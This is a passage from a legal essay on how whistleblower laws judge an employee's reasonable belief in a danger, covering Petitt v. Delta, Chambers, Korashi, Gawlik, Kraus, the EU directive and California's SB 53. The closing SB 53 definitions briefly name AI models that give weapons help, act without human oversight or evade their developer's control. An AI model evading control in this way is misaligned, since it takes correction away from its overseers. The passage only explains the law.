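*Evans* shows how much difference aviation regulation made in Petitt's case. Evans also complained that poor training would put people at risk, but the environmental laws he sued under did not cover that complaint. Aviation regulations, by contrast, cover training, rest and safety management in detail. If the FAA had never adopted its SMS rules, Petitt's complaints about fatigue and falsified records would still have concerned possible violations, but the November email would have been mostly a complaint about unpleasant managers.

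One objection is that almost any grievance could then become a safety report. An employee who dislikes her supervisor can say that he creates fear, that fear discourages reporting, and that poor reporting breaches the SMS rules. The trial judge in *Sanders* worried similarly about treating every cost saving as a safety measure. Petitt's case does not fully resolve this objection. Her January report gave particular incidents and examples, which makes it a much safer precedent than the email. Someone who wrote only that morale was low and people were scared would have more trouble showing a reasonable belief in a violation.

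Timing is a second difficulty, because airlines had until January 2018 to comply with the SMS rules, and Delta might have argued that it could not yet have violated them in November 2015. Morris's discussion of Petitt's belief does not address the deadline. The best answer is probably that Petitt believed Delta already had an SMS and was not following it, and that a pilot can reasonably be mistaken about when a regulation takes effect. Another answer is that *Sylvester* also protects reports of violations that are likely to happen. Neither answer is a holding in *Petitt*.

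Once the FAA accepts the SMS an airline has written, the airline must comply with it. A company's own plan can thus become a standard that employees may report it for breaking. The same idea is behind protecting reports that an AI developer has breached its published framework.

The Board has since protected another report about a pattern of failures. In *Jones v. Exclusive Jets* (2024), summarized in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, an employee emailed management a list of safety complaints, including that crews were not logging defects. As in *Petitt*, a specific FAA rule connected the pattern to a possible violation.

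### Delta's arguments

Delta denied retaliating. After the 2020 decision, it said it had "zero tolerance for retaliation in any form", as Niles reported in *Tribunal Rules Delta ‘Retaliated’ Against Pilot For Safety Report*.

Delta's main defense was that the Nabors interview, not the safety report, had caused the referral. An airline that hears worrying things about a pilot's mental health has to look into them, and Delta pointed to the Germanwings disaster of 2015, in which a co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner. It asked how Graham could have ignored the advice of the company's top doctor.

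This is a serious argument, and one of Petitt's own witnesses agreed that airlines must investigate such concerns, but it failed on the facts. Graham had raised a Section 15 four months before the interview, and the interview took place only because of Petitt's report. Morris found that Puckett, rather than the company's doctor, had largely directed the process. Graham also admitted under oath that the signs of a mental problem were "evident in the report", which makes it hard for Delta to deny that the protected report contributed to its decision.

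Delta also argued that the referral had not harmed Petitt, since she kept her pay. Morris replied that questioning a pilot's sanity can end her career, and he held that any referral for a mental health evaluation counts as an unfavorable action. The Board found this rule too broad and held that whether a referral counts depends on the facts of each case, including whether the employer acted in good faith. The narrower rule did not help Delta, because the Board accepted that this referral had been in bad faith.

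Two procedural arguments also failed. Delta argued that the Railway Labor Act, which governs disputes over airline union contracts, barred the Labor Department from hearing the case, but the Board saw no contract term it needed to interpret. Delta also argued that an arbitration award bound Petitt, but Morris refused to apply it because the arbitrator had never considered whether Delta had retaliated against her.

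Delta did much better on remedies. Petitt had asked for $30 million, and Morris awarded her $500,000 for distress and damage to her reputation. He also ordered Delta to pay her at least as much as its highest-paid first officer from then on, and to restore her lost vacation days or pay her $52,522.03 for them. The Board upheld only the vacation award. It found too little evidence for the $500,000 and called the pay increase a legal error, since it would leave her better off than before the retaliation. It sent both questions back to Morris.

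The case ended before Morris decided them. Delta asked the Eleventh Circuit to review the Board's ruling in May 2022. A month later, in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Order Granting Complainant's Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* (2022), Morris told the airline to send his 2020 decision to its pilots and flight operations managers within 30 days. Delta later dropped its appeal, according to AVweb's *Delta Abandons Appeal Of Pilot Suspension Award*. Claims Journal's *Delta Air Settles with Pilot who Raised Safety Concerns* (2022) reports that Morris approved a settlement on October 21, 2022. The magazine Flying reported that the sum was believed to be $500,000. The Board's ruling on liability stands, but no federal appeals court has reviewed it.

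### The gaps in the Boeing 787

The dispute over the Boeing 787 involved much more disagreement about engineering than *Petitt* did, though it is a technical dispute and not a court ruling on reasonable belief. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, told a US Senate subcommittee that workers joining sections of the aircraft's fuselage had left small gaps unfilled and used excessive force to make the sections fit. Boeing's limit for such gaps was five thousandths of an inch. Salehpour believed the resulting stress could wear out the structure early and that an aircraft might eventually break apart in flight.

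Boeing replied that it had found no fatigue in a test airframe after 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the 44,000 it expected a 787 to make in its lifetime. It added that inspections of hundreds of aircraft in service had found none either. The FAA opened an investigation into his claims.

Both sides agreed that Boeing had found gaps wider than its limit some years earlier and had stopped delivering 787s for long periods while it dealt with them. They disagreed about how common such gaps still were and whether they would shorten an aircraft's life. More measurements could settle only the first question, since an engineer can be right that a gap is too wide but wrong that it will cause a crash. Boeing's test is strong evidence on the second question, provided that the test airframe had gaps and stresses like those in the aircraft Salehpour was worried about.

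Congress extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers at the end of 2020. In a case like Salehpour's, the employee would probably do best to rely on the measurements. A manufacturer has to build each aircraft to the FAA-approved design, so a reasonable belief that the gaps exceeded the approved limit could support a report of a violation, much as the SMS rules did for Petitt. The fatigue test would not rebut that report. The manufacturer would do better to show that the FAA had accepted the wider gaps and that the employee knew it, as in *Hindsman*.

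An employee who reported only that the aircraft would break apart would have to defend that prediction. A judge would have to consider how much of the test evidence the employee had seen. An FAA finding for either side would help settle the engineering question, but it would not help decide whether the belief was reasonable in April 2024.

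## How likely a danger must be: Chambers v. Department of the Interior

Unlike Petitt, who needed an aviation rule that Delta might be breaking, a federal employee can be protected for warning of a danger even if no rule is being broken. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian employees of the US government when they disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The act lists this category separately from violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority, so the danger may come from a lawful decision.

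Other laws have since adopted the phrase, including California's SB 53, which reverses the two adjectives. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, brought the leading case on how the phrase applies to uncertain harm. The Interior Department dismissed her in 2004 after she told a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. She won her job back six and a half years later, after two appeals.

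### The police chief and the newspaper

According to the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the White House budget office decided in 2003 not to seek more money for the Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. Chambers gave an interview to a Washington Post reporter on November 20. The article, published on December 2, reported her as saying that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She emailed similar warnings to a congressional staff member the day the article appeared.

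That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, told her to give no more interviews without permission. Three days later he put her on leave, and he soon proposed to dismiss her on six charges, including making public remarks about security. The department dismissed her the following July.

Federal employees can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which is separate from the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board. In 2006 the MSPB upheld Chambers's dismissal and held that the law protected none of her warnings. It described the case as "a classic policy disagreement over which reasonable minds might differ". By that reasoning, the law would protect few reports of a contested risk, because officials who have considered and accepted a risk can usually find reasonable people who agree with them.

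### Policies that reasonable people may debate

The MSPB had taken its rule from a long dispute about college courses at an Air Force base in Nevada. John White managed the courses. In 1992 he said the Air Force's new standards for the colleges that taught them were too rigid and burdensome, and the Air Force reassigned him. He claimed that he had disclosed gross mismanagement. The MSPB ruled for him because he knew the program well and colleagues in similar jobs shared his view.

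The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most MSPB decisions, found this insufficient. Its decision in *Lachance v. White* (1999) set out the test of objective reasonableness that still applies to federal employees. The test is whether a "disinterested observer" who knew the main facts that the employee knew, along with any that were "readily ascertainable", could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed gross mismanagement. The court now uses the same test for the other categories, including dangers. Agreement among colleagues is relevant but cannot establish a reasonable belief by itself. The test can also count against an employee, because it includes facts she did not know but could easily have found out.

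White's case returned to the Federal Circuit five years later. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the court held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the agency's error "is not debatable among reasonable people". The critics need not be unanimous, since "not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person". White lost because he knew of complaints from only thirteen colleges, while at least fifty took part in the program, and his own lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree about it.

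This rule makes sense for gross mismanagement, because Congress added the word "gross" in 1989 to narrow that category. The Federal Circuit noted that the rule does not apply to alleged violations of statutes or regulations. An employee can reasonably believe that someone broke the law even if the point is debatable.

In *Chambers* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the rule does not apply to dangers either. Chambers had disagreed with a budget decision, but she might also have disclosed a danger resulting from it. Judge Mayer, who dissented in part because he thought her fears too speculative, agreed that the MSPB had confused the two categories.

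The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" from protection, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication is evidence of wrongdoing or danger in one of the listed categories. For dangers, this confirms what the Federal Circuit had already held in *Chambers*. The Act also wrote the disinterested-observer test into the statute. It left the *White* rule in place for gross mismanagement, and the court applied that rule again in 2017 in *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board*.

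The law can therefore protect an employee who reports a danger even when reasonable people support the policy behind it. But if well-informed people think the harm will probably never happen, their opinion is relevant because the court made the likelihood of harm part of the test.

### Likelihood, timing and gravity

The Federal Circuit gave three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how serious its consequences would be. A disclosure should not receive protection if harm could result only "under speculative or improbable conditions". Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future. The court said likelihood and timing affect how specific the danger is, while the consequences affect how substantial it is.

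The court returned the case to the MSPB, whose two members upheld the dismissal again but could not agree on why. Chambers appealed again, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) the Federal Circuit decided for itself that her statement about the parkway was protected.

Likelihood and timing were easy to establish because the harm was "certain, as it had already occurred". On gravity, the court called an increase in traffic accidents a significant and serious danger, without requiring any deaths. Chambers had also identified the cause, the reduction from four officers to two.

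The weakest part of her statement was the link between the patrols and the accidents. In its opinion, the court cited no accident figures and did not consider whether heavier traffic might explain the increase. It still found her belief reasonable, based on her expertise in public safety, her knowledge of the area, and Murphy's acknowledgment that police staffing could affect traffic safety. This suggests that an experienced employee does not need a statistical study to reasonably believe that something is causing a harm.

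The parkway statement is of limited help to someone who warns of a harm that has never happened, because the accidents had already increased. More useful are the earlier cases that the Federal Circuit collected, from which it concluded that successful employees had shown either actual past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". In *Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992), a designer of body armor reported that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than those the Army had told him to design for. In its summary, the court mentions no soldier the armor had failed to protect. In *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), an employee objected to a plan to make people without suitable training responsible for safety in transporting nuclear weapons. The court held only that her allegations were detailed enough for the MSPB to hear the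 case.

Braga could compare the armor's specification with the weapons soldiers would face, and Johnston could describe the training the work required. Neither had to show that an accident had happened. Even Mayer accepted that the danger in *Braga* was specific. He contrasted it with Chambers's fears about "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors". That phrase fairly describes some of her warnings, but not the one about the parkway.

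### Which of her warnings qualified

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board, with two new members, reviewed the rest of Chambers's statements. Its conclusions depended heavily on supporting detail.

| What Chambers said | Protected? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dealers were taking over smaller parks after officers moved to the monuments | Yes | The harm had already happened and had an identified cause |
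| With two officers on the George Washington Parkway, police had turned their backs on drunk drivers | Yes | The failure to make arrests had already happened and endangered other people |
| There were too few officers to protect the "green spaces" | Yes | More detailed statements supported this general one |
| Officers guarding monuments worked 12-hour shifts with few breaks | No | She gave no example of fatigue affecting public safety |
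| She feared harm or death to a visitor or employee | No | Nothing she said showed that this was likely |
| The staffing crisis would "almost surely" cause a death or the loss of a monument | No | The prediction was too speculative |

A general warning can thus qualify if the employee also gives the specific facts behind it. The MSPB rejected the prediction about deaths and monuments because Chambers provided nothing with it "by which the appellant's predictions can be judged". It accepted that some staffing level might be low enough to make such a prediction reasonable, but she had not shown that she believed the force had reached that level.

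The department could still try to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Three charges had survived, including one for disclosing a budget request. The Federal Circuit had held that this was not a safety disclosure. The MSPB found that the department's evidence was weak and that its officials had a strong motive to retaliate. It ordered the department to reinstate Chambers with back pay.

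PEER, the group that represented her, said in 2008 that the department's inspector general had just found that the Park Police were still short of officers and money. Under the Federal Circuit's reasoning in *White*, that finding could not count in her favor, because later reports are relevant only where they reflect information the employee could have had at the time.

### Whether grave harm can make up for long odds

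Suppose an engineer has good evidence that a dam has a 2 percent chance of failing this winter and that a failure would kill 500 people. The expected loss is ten lives, which is probably more than the shortage of patrol officers would have caused. A court that multiplied likelihood by gravity would protect the engineer's report, but a court that first required some minimum likelihood might not, because most people would call a 2 percent chance improbable.

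The wording of the 2008 opinion favors requiring a minimum likelihood. It denies protection to dangers that depend on "speculative or improbable conditions" and makes no exception for catastrophic harm. The statute also requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, and the court treated likelihood as part of being specific. On this reading, a huge death toll makes a danger more substantial but no more specific. In practice, employees seem to have little trouble showing that the harm is serious enough. In a hospital security case, the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the prospect of bodily injury to staff was sufficient.

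Good arguments also support weighing the two together. The court called these considerations "factors" that guide a decision, and judges normally balance factors against each other. The legislative history's example of the inadequate reactor cooling system also supports this reading, since a serious reactor accident is unlikely in any given year. Neither opinion gives a minimum probability or defines "likely", which British tribunals have also had to interpret.

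The MSPB rejected Chambers's gravest predictions because she had not supported them, and it never estimated their probability. Its decision therefore does not show that the gravity of a danger matters little, or how the MSPB would treat the engineer, who has good evidence of a small probability of harm.

The drunk-driving statement suggests a way to avoid this problem. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so any one missed arrest was unlikely to lead to an injury. The MSPB found it enough that the police had stopped doing something that protected other road users, and did not require a crash or an estimate of the odds of one. Similarly, the engineer could report a cracked spillway instead of predicting a flood. Crosby could not have done this, because his chain of assumptions began with a program that nobody had written.

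This approach has a limit, because every safeguard has some defect and a trivial one should not qualify. On the most plausible reading of the cases, an employee must first identify an existing problem that could realistically lead to harm, and a court may then accept a lower probability of harm if the harm would be very grave. This reading is an inference from the results in *Chambers* and *Braga*, neither of which states such a rule.

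*Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) involved a grave but uncertain danger. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then canceled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, thought this was dangerous and told a reporter. The agency later dismissed him for disclosing sensitive security information. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect public disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that this exception did not apply to him, because the agency's own regulations were not "law" in this sense and the statute behind them did not itself prohibit his disclosure. The Court did not decide whether he reasonably believed that the cancellations created a substantial and specific danger. He would have had a good argument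 under the *Chambers* factors, because the agency itself had issued the warning and the missions were only days away.

### The same phrase at a nuclear site

The Energy Department uses nearly the same words in its rules for contractors, 10 C.F.R. Part 708. Section 708.5 protects an employee who discloses what he reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger "to employees or to public health or safety", so a danger to co-workers is enough.

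The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Curtis Hall II* (2025) applied the *Chambers* factors to the case of an instrument technician at Hanford. Hall had fourteen years of experience in nuclear facilities and a degree in electrical engineering. In August 2022 he joined a contractor at a building that stores capsules of radioactive cesium and strontium under water. The contractor dismissed him less than two months later, during his probation. He said he had raised four safety concerns. After a six-day hearing, the department's administrative judge, James Thompson, held that the rules protected none of them.

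One concern was slippery algae in a parking lot, where water ran off an outdoor cooling unit. Thompson accepted that someone could slip at any time and that a fall could injure or kill. But the area was easy to see and avoid, cones marked it, and staff swept it regularly. He found the likelihood of harm "very low" and held that Hall could not reasonably have believed the danger was substantial and specific. In this case, the low likelihood outweighed the immediacy of the risk and the possibility of death. This was an initial decision about a slipping hazard, so it does little to settle whether low likelihood would also outweigh a possible catastrophe.

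Hall's most alarming concern was about a flow switch in the storage pool. The original manufacturer had gone out of business in the 1970s, so technicians used a different switch and cut its metal paddle to fit. Hall believed that the switch helped control the pool's water level and that its failure could expose the capsules and cause a nuclear accident. In fact, it monitored the flow of water to a detector that would warn of a slow radioactive leak. Hall had attended the briefing but never asked to see the written work instructions, which covered the replacement and the cut. Thompson held that a reasonable person in Hall's position could readily have learned that Hall was wrong. He reached a similar conclusion about a second switch, which Hall thought protected the filtering of radioactive air but which protected a heater from damage.

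Chambers's expertise had made her belief more reasonable, but Hall's counted against him because Thompson reasoned that someone with his background should have understood how the site approved replacement parts. If applied strictly, this reasoning could be hard on a new employee, who may not know which documents to request. It also means that *Hall* involved a factual mistake more than a disagreement among experts. The case would have been closer to a contested-risk case if Hall and the engineers had agreed on what the switch did but disagreed about how likely it was to fail.

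In an older case under the same program, the Department of Energy (2000) considered a complaint from an employee who had no access to the reassuring facts. Thomas Dwyer, a pipefitter, had reported dust falling from the rafters of a former uranium plant in Ohio. The contractor's safety manager knew from the workers' radiation readings that there had been no problem, but called this knowledge "an unfair advantage" and agreed that a pipefitter without the readings could reasonably be concerned. The hearing officer held that Dwyer's report was protected whether or not the dust was dangerous. The rule then required a "good faith" belief, which the department interpreted as a reasonable one. Dwyer still lost because the contractor proved that it would have dismissed him even if he had not made the report.

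## A surgeon's allegations and the British and European tests: Korashi v. Abertawe

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker in England, Scotland or Wales may report a danger to a single person, and needs only a reasonable belief that her information "tends to show" it. British law has no counterpart to the American phrase "substantial and specific danger". In *Korashi v. Abertawe* (2011), a hospital doctor had accused a colleague of harming patients. The case is useful mainly for its standard for experts, whose beliefs a tribunal judges by what an expert would know and check.

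### What the information must tend to show

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Y A Soh v Imperial College of Science Technology and Medicine* (2015) sets out the statutory list. The worker's information must tend to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, damage to the environment, the concealment of any listed matter, or that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The statute therefore covers reports of dangers as well as violations.

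*Mr David Raw v Force Contracting Services Ltd*, a 2025 employment tribunal judgment, sets out the usual elements of the test. The worker must disclose information. She must believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the listed matters, and both beliefs must be reasonable.

What a worker must prove also depends on whom she tells. If she goes to her employer, she has little more to prove, but if she goes to an outside body such as the police, she must also reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is "substantially true". Until June 2013 she generally had to act in good faith as well, and Korashi brought his case under that rule. According to *Whistleblowing Law and Practice* (Lewis, Bowers and colleagues, 2020), bad faith can now reduce her compensation but no longer removes her protection.

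### Three reports about one surgeon

Ihab Korashi was a staff-grade obstetrician and gynecologist, below the rank of consultant, at a hospital trust in South Wales. In December 2002 the trust appointed a consultant identified as Mr A in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment, *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011). The two men operated together only once, but Korashi came to believe that Mr A was not competent to do the job. Their conflict led to 20 grievances and 11 tribunal claims. Three of Korashi's reports were at issue in the appeal.

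In January 2005 Korashi wrote to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, about six of Mr A's patients, none of whom had died. A retired consultant had already investigated these cases for the trust and found that Mr A had treated four of the patients correctly. The notes of a fifth were missing, and the consultant left out the sixth because she was suing. The trust told Korashi only that it would take no action. The employment tribunal held that it was not objectively reasonable for such an experienced doctor to believe all his allegations, and that he should have contacted the investigator before going to the GMC. It accepted that "a hospital cleaner or nurse" might have hesitated to contact the investigator.

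Korashi's lawyer argued that it was enough for the gist of the complaint, that Mr A was not properly qualified, to be substantially true. This had some support. In August 2005, reviewers from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists recommended that Mr A retrain for two years, and around that time he agreed to operate only on benign cases, under supervision. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) still thought that each allegation had to pass the test when a worker went to an outsider, but it did not need to decide the point because it upheld a finding that Korashi had acted in bad faith.

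In May 2006 Korashi told the police that Mr A's gross negligence had caused four deaths, and the trust suspended him because of this report. A professor from another hospital reviewed the records and found no connection between the deaths and Mr A's competence. Mr A had not operated on three of the four patients. The professor thought Korashi had made the allegation without knowing what was in the records. The EAT upheld the finding that Korashi had neither held a reasonable belief nor acted in good faith.

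Four weeks after going to the police, Korashi sent the trust a list of 120 patients, most of them with cancer, who he said had suffered from Mr A's treatment. The trust conceded that he reasonably believed some of this information, which was enough for a report to an employer. The professor later examined ten of the cases and found no negligence, though he questioned Mr A's qualifications and training. Korashi lost on this report only because the tribunal found that he had written it out of "personal malice".

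The result might be different today because the good-faith condition is gone. The list of 120 patients would probably qualify for protection if Korashi also reasonably believed that disclosing it was in the public interest. He would still have to connect the disclosure to some harm, and the trust attributed his suspension to his visit to the police.

### What an expert must know and check

The Employment Appeal Tribunal explained objective reasonableness with the example of a healthy young man who goes into hospital with a sports injury and dies on the operating table. A lay observer might reasonably believe that someone had breached a duty. An experienced surgeon who knows the risks of the operation and what happened during it might reasonably be expected to reach a different view. The surgeon's opinion deserves respect because of his training, but he is "expected to look at all the material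 including the records" before he reports.

OSHA's guide to the American nuclear law also allows a higher standard for experienced safety staff, but it is less specific than *Korashi* about what they have to do. The EAT specified reading the records, and treated the failure to do so as evidence that the belief was unreasonable.

One uncomfortable consequence is that the people best able to recognize a technical risk may face the strictest test. A porter and a surgeon could make the same report about the same death, and only the porter would be protected. There are reasons to treat them differently, since a surgeon's accusation is more damaging because people are more likely to believe it, and a surgeon can usually check it more easily.

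Expertise can also help the employee. Suppose a patient wakes from a routine knee operation with a numb foot. A porter may have no reason to think anything went wrong, so his report might be little more than a guess. But a surgeon who recognizes the pattern of numbness as a sign of nerve damage can reasonably report a possible error. Chambers benefited in this way when the Federal Circuit relied on her police experience to connect patrols with accidents.

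*Korashi* does not show that an expert is unreasonable whenever other experts disagree. Korashi's allegation to the police failed largely on the facts, because he blamed a surgeon for the deaths of patients, most of whom the surgeon had not operated on. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *N Hall v Paragon Finance PLC* (2024) involved a more genuine professional disagreement. Nicolas Hall, a part-qualified internal auditor, thought that a lender had failed to follow accounting standards for several years. His far more experienced director said the standards could be interpreted differently, and the external auditor, KPMG, had approved the report.

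An employment tribunal thought Hall had a good chance of showing that one of his disclosures rested on a reasonable belief, despite his inexperience, because it believed his professional body had told him there was a breach. The body had told him only what to do if he thought there was one, and the EAT set the finding aside. The ruling concerned a request for temporary relief before the full hearing, so nobody had yet decided whether a junior auditor could reasonably disagree with his seniors. The tribunal's mistake suggests how valuable a supportive opinion from outside the company could be to an employee in that position.

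An employer's own inquiry does not determine whether a disclosure is protected either. Thompsons Solicitors' *Objective disclosure* describes a doctor named Beatt, whose hospital dismissed him after finding his safety allegations "entirely without merit". The employment tribunal upheld his claim. Lewis and colleagues note that an employer has no defense merely because it did not believe a disclosure was protected.

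### Gawlik and the paper files

The European Court of Human Rights considered the duty to check in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a case similar to *Korashi*. Lothar Gawlik was the deputy chief physician of a department at Liechtenstein's national hospital. In 2014 he saw in the electronic records that four patients had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that his superior had been deliberately ending patients' lives and reported him to the public prosecutor. The hospital dismissed Gawlik. An outside expert later found that the patients had needed the palliative treatment they received.

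Gawlik knew that the electronic records were incomplete. He could have consulted the paper files and seen from them that his suspicion was unfounded. The court held unanimously that his dismissal did not violate his right to freedom of expression. It accepted that he had believed his allegation and had not acted from improper motives, but found that he had not carefully verified the information to the extent the circumstances permitted.

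Gawlik's case is the better guide to the duty to check because he was honest and still lost. In *Korashi*, the tribunal's finding of malice influenced almost everything else. The words about circumstances also limit the duty in a way that the EAT's example does not. A doctor should not lose protection for failing to read records that the hospital has locked away.

The duty to check is harder to apply when the danger is urgent. A more serious accusation calls for more careful checking, but if it is true, more people could die during a delay. Gawlik could have checked the files quickly, so the court did not have to decide how long an employee should keep investigating while people may be dying.

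### Passing on information one does not fully believe

*Soh* helps an employee who has checked what she can but is still unsure, because it distinguishes believing that something is true from believing that the information tends to show it. Yeong-Ah Soh, a physicist, lectured at Imperial College London. Students rated her the worst of 31 lecturers in her department. She replied that some colleagues made their courses too easy, and that students had told her one of them, Dr McPhail, revealed what would be in his exam. The college cleared McPhail and dismissed Soh for making a vexatious allegation.

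The employment tribunal held that Soh's disclosures were not protected because she did not believe that McPhail was undermining the exam system. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal should instead have considered whether she believed that what the students had told her *tended to show* that he was. The law can protect a worker who passes on information from someone else that she cannot assess, if she reasonably believes that it tends to show wrongdoing.

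By the same reasoning, an engineer could report a worrying test result even if she thought the instrument was probably faulty. The EAT did not decide that in *Soh*, and it added a qualification that matters for experts. It quoted an earlier case, *Darnton v. University of Surrey*, for the point that the more direct knowledge a worker claims to have, the more relevant her belief in the facts becomes. An engineer who ran the test herself and knew that the instrument was broken could hardly say that the result tended to show anything.

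### What "likely" means: Kraus and Babula

Soh's students had described something that had already happened. A worker who warns of a future event also has to deal with the word "likely", which the EAT interpreted strictly in *Kraus v. Penna* (decided in November 2003, reported in 2004). According to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*, Kraus was a human resources consultant who helped a company with a redundancy program. He told one of its directors that the plan could breach employment law. The company soon ended his work, citing his appearance, demeanor and lack of enthusiasm.

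The EAT held that "likely" meant more probable than not. Kraus believed only that a breach was possible, depending on what the company eventually did, so his claim failed. The EAT also held that a worker could not rely on a legal obligation that did not exist, however reasonable his belief in it.

The Court of Appeal's *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) concerned the second of those holdings. Babula, an American lecturer at a London college, heard from students that his predecessor had separated Muslims from non-Muslims in class and had wished for a September 11-style attack in London. He reported this to the CIA and the FBI, and then to the police. The employment tribunal thought the remarks amounted at worst to inciting religious hatred, which was not yet a crime, and dismissed his claim because of *Kraus*. The Court of Appeal disagreed. *Whistleblowing Kraus v Penna* (Barnett, 2007)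 explains that a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the offense or obligation exists.

*Babula*'s effect on the other holding is less clear. Thompsons Solicitors' *Babula v Waltham Forest College* quotes the court as saying that the word "likely" does not imply "that the whistle-blower must be right", or that the facts must objectively disclose a likely offense. A tribunal should therefore assess likelihood by what the worker reasonably believed, not by what the tribunal later learns. The quotation does not settle how high the likelihood must be. The safest reading is that a worker may still have to believe that a breach is more probable than not, but that this belief can be wrong.

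If that is correct, *Babula* would not have helped Kraus on the level of risk. He lost on that point because of his own belief, much as Pierce's candor about saccharin counted against her. A consultant who reasonably overestimated the risk would be better protected than one who accurately estimated it at 30 percent.

### A 10 percent risk of death

A small risk of grave harm may still qualify, because the safety clause covers a person who "is being" endangered, and someone can be in danger without being hurt. Suppose a patient is attached to a hospital pump with a fault that gives it a 10 percent chance of delivering a fatal dose. The patient will probably survive, but he is in danger now. A nurse who reports the fault does not have to predict anything, so the meaning of "likely" does not matter.

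The clause on the environment instead covers an environment that has been, is being or is likely to be "damaged". Read literally, it would not cover a 10 percent chance that a tank will leak into a river if "likely" means more probable than not. The contrast supports reading "endangered" as exposure to a risk, though none of the British decisions discussed here settles whether that reading is correct or how large a risk must be to count as a danger.

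The word "likely" matters again if the pump is still in a storeroom, because the risk then depends on both the probability that the hospital will use the pump and the probability that the pump will kill the patient if used.

| Chance the hospital uses the pump | Chance of death if it does | Overall chance of death | Is a patient "likely to be endangered" under *Kraus*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 7% | Yes |
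| 30% | 10% | 3% | No |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | No |

The last row shows a weakness in this reading. The nurse would be protected for reporting a 7 percent chance of death but not for reporting a 30 percent chance, because only the probability of exposure counts toward "likely". A tribunal could avoid that result by holding that keeping a lethal pump where staff might pick it up already endangers patients, or by setting a lower threshold for "likely". Under the *Chambers* factors, an American court would at least directly consider the likelihood and gravity of the death.

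If the hospital had breached a duty to withdraw faulty pumps, the nurse could report that breach and avoid this calculation. Kraus had no existing breach to report because the company had not yet carried out its plan.

### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which does not bind Britain, mainly covers reports of breaches of EU law. The EU adopted it in October 2019 and gave member states until December 2021 to write it into national law. It applies to listed areas that, according to Lewis and colleagues, include product safety, transport, nuclear safety, the environment, public health and data privacy.

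Under Article 6, a person must have had "reasonable grounds to believe", when she made the report, that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. This sounds stricter than "tends to show" and is closer to the British rule for reports to outsiders. But she does not need proof, because the directive defines information on breaches to include reasonable suspicions. The breach may also be a future one, provided it is "very likely to occur". A 10 percent chance of a breach would not be enough, even if the consequences would be terrible.

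Under the directive, people who go to the press or the public must normally have reported to the authorities first and received no appropriate response in time. They may skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it risks irreversible damage. The word "may" allows for uncertain harm. However, this exception only widens the choice of whom to tell, and the person still needs a breach to report, so a grave but lawful danger is not enough.

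The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the directive to reports of infringements of the act, and this extension has applied since August 2, 2026. An employee's exact rights still depend on the national law that implements the directive. Some reports about AI products could already qualify under the older categories, such as product safety or privacy.

The extension covers a developer's breaches of the act, but not every frightening result from a test of an AI model. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reasonably believes that her company skipped such an assessment could report a present breach, as Petitt did with Delta's safety management, even if she thought a disaster unlikely.

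## What the AI whistleblower laws require an employee to believe

The EU's AI Act gives employees a protected way to report breaches of the act. California's SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. The law also requires AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No court appears to have interpreted its whistleblower provisions yet, so lawyers have to infer their meaning from the wording and from cases on older laws.

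### What SB 53 counts as a danger

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", developers that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing information if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it shows that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

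A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
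- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

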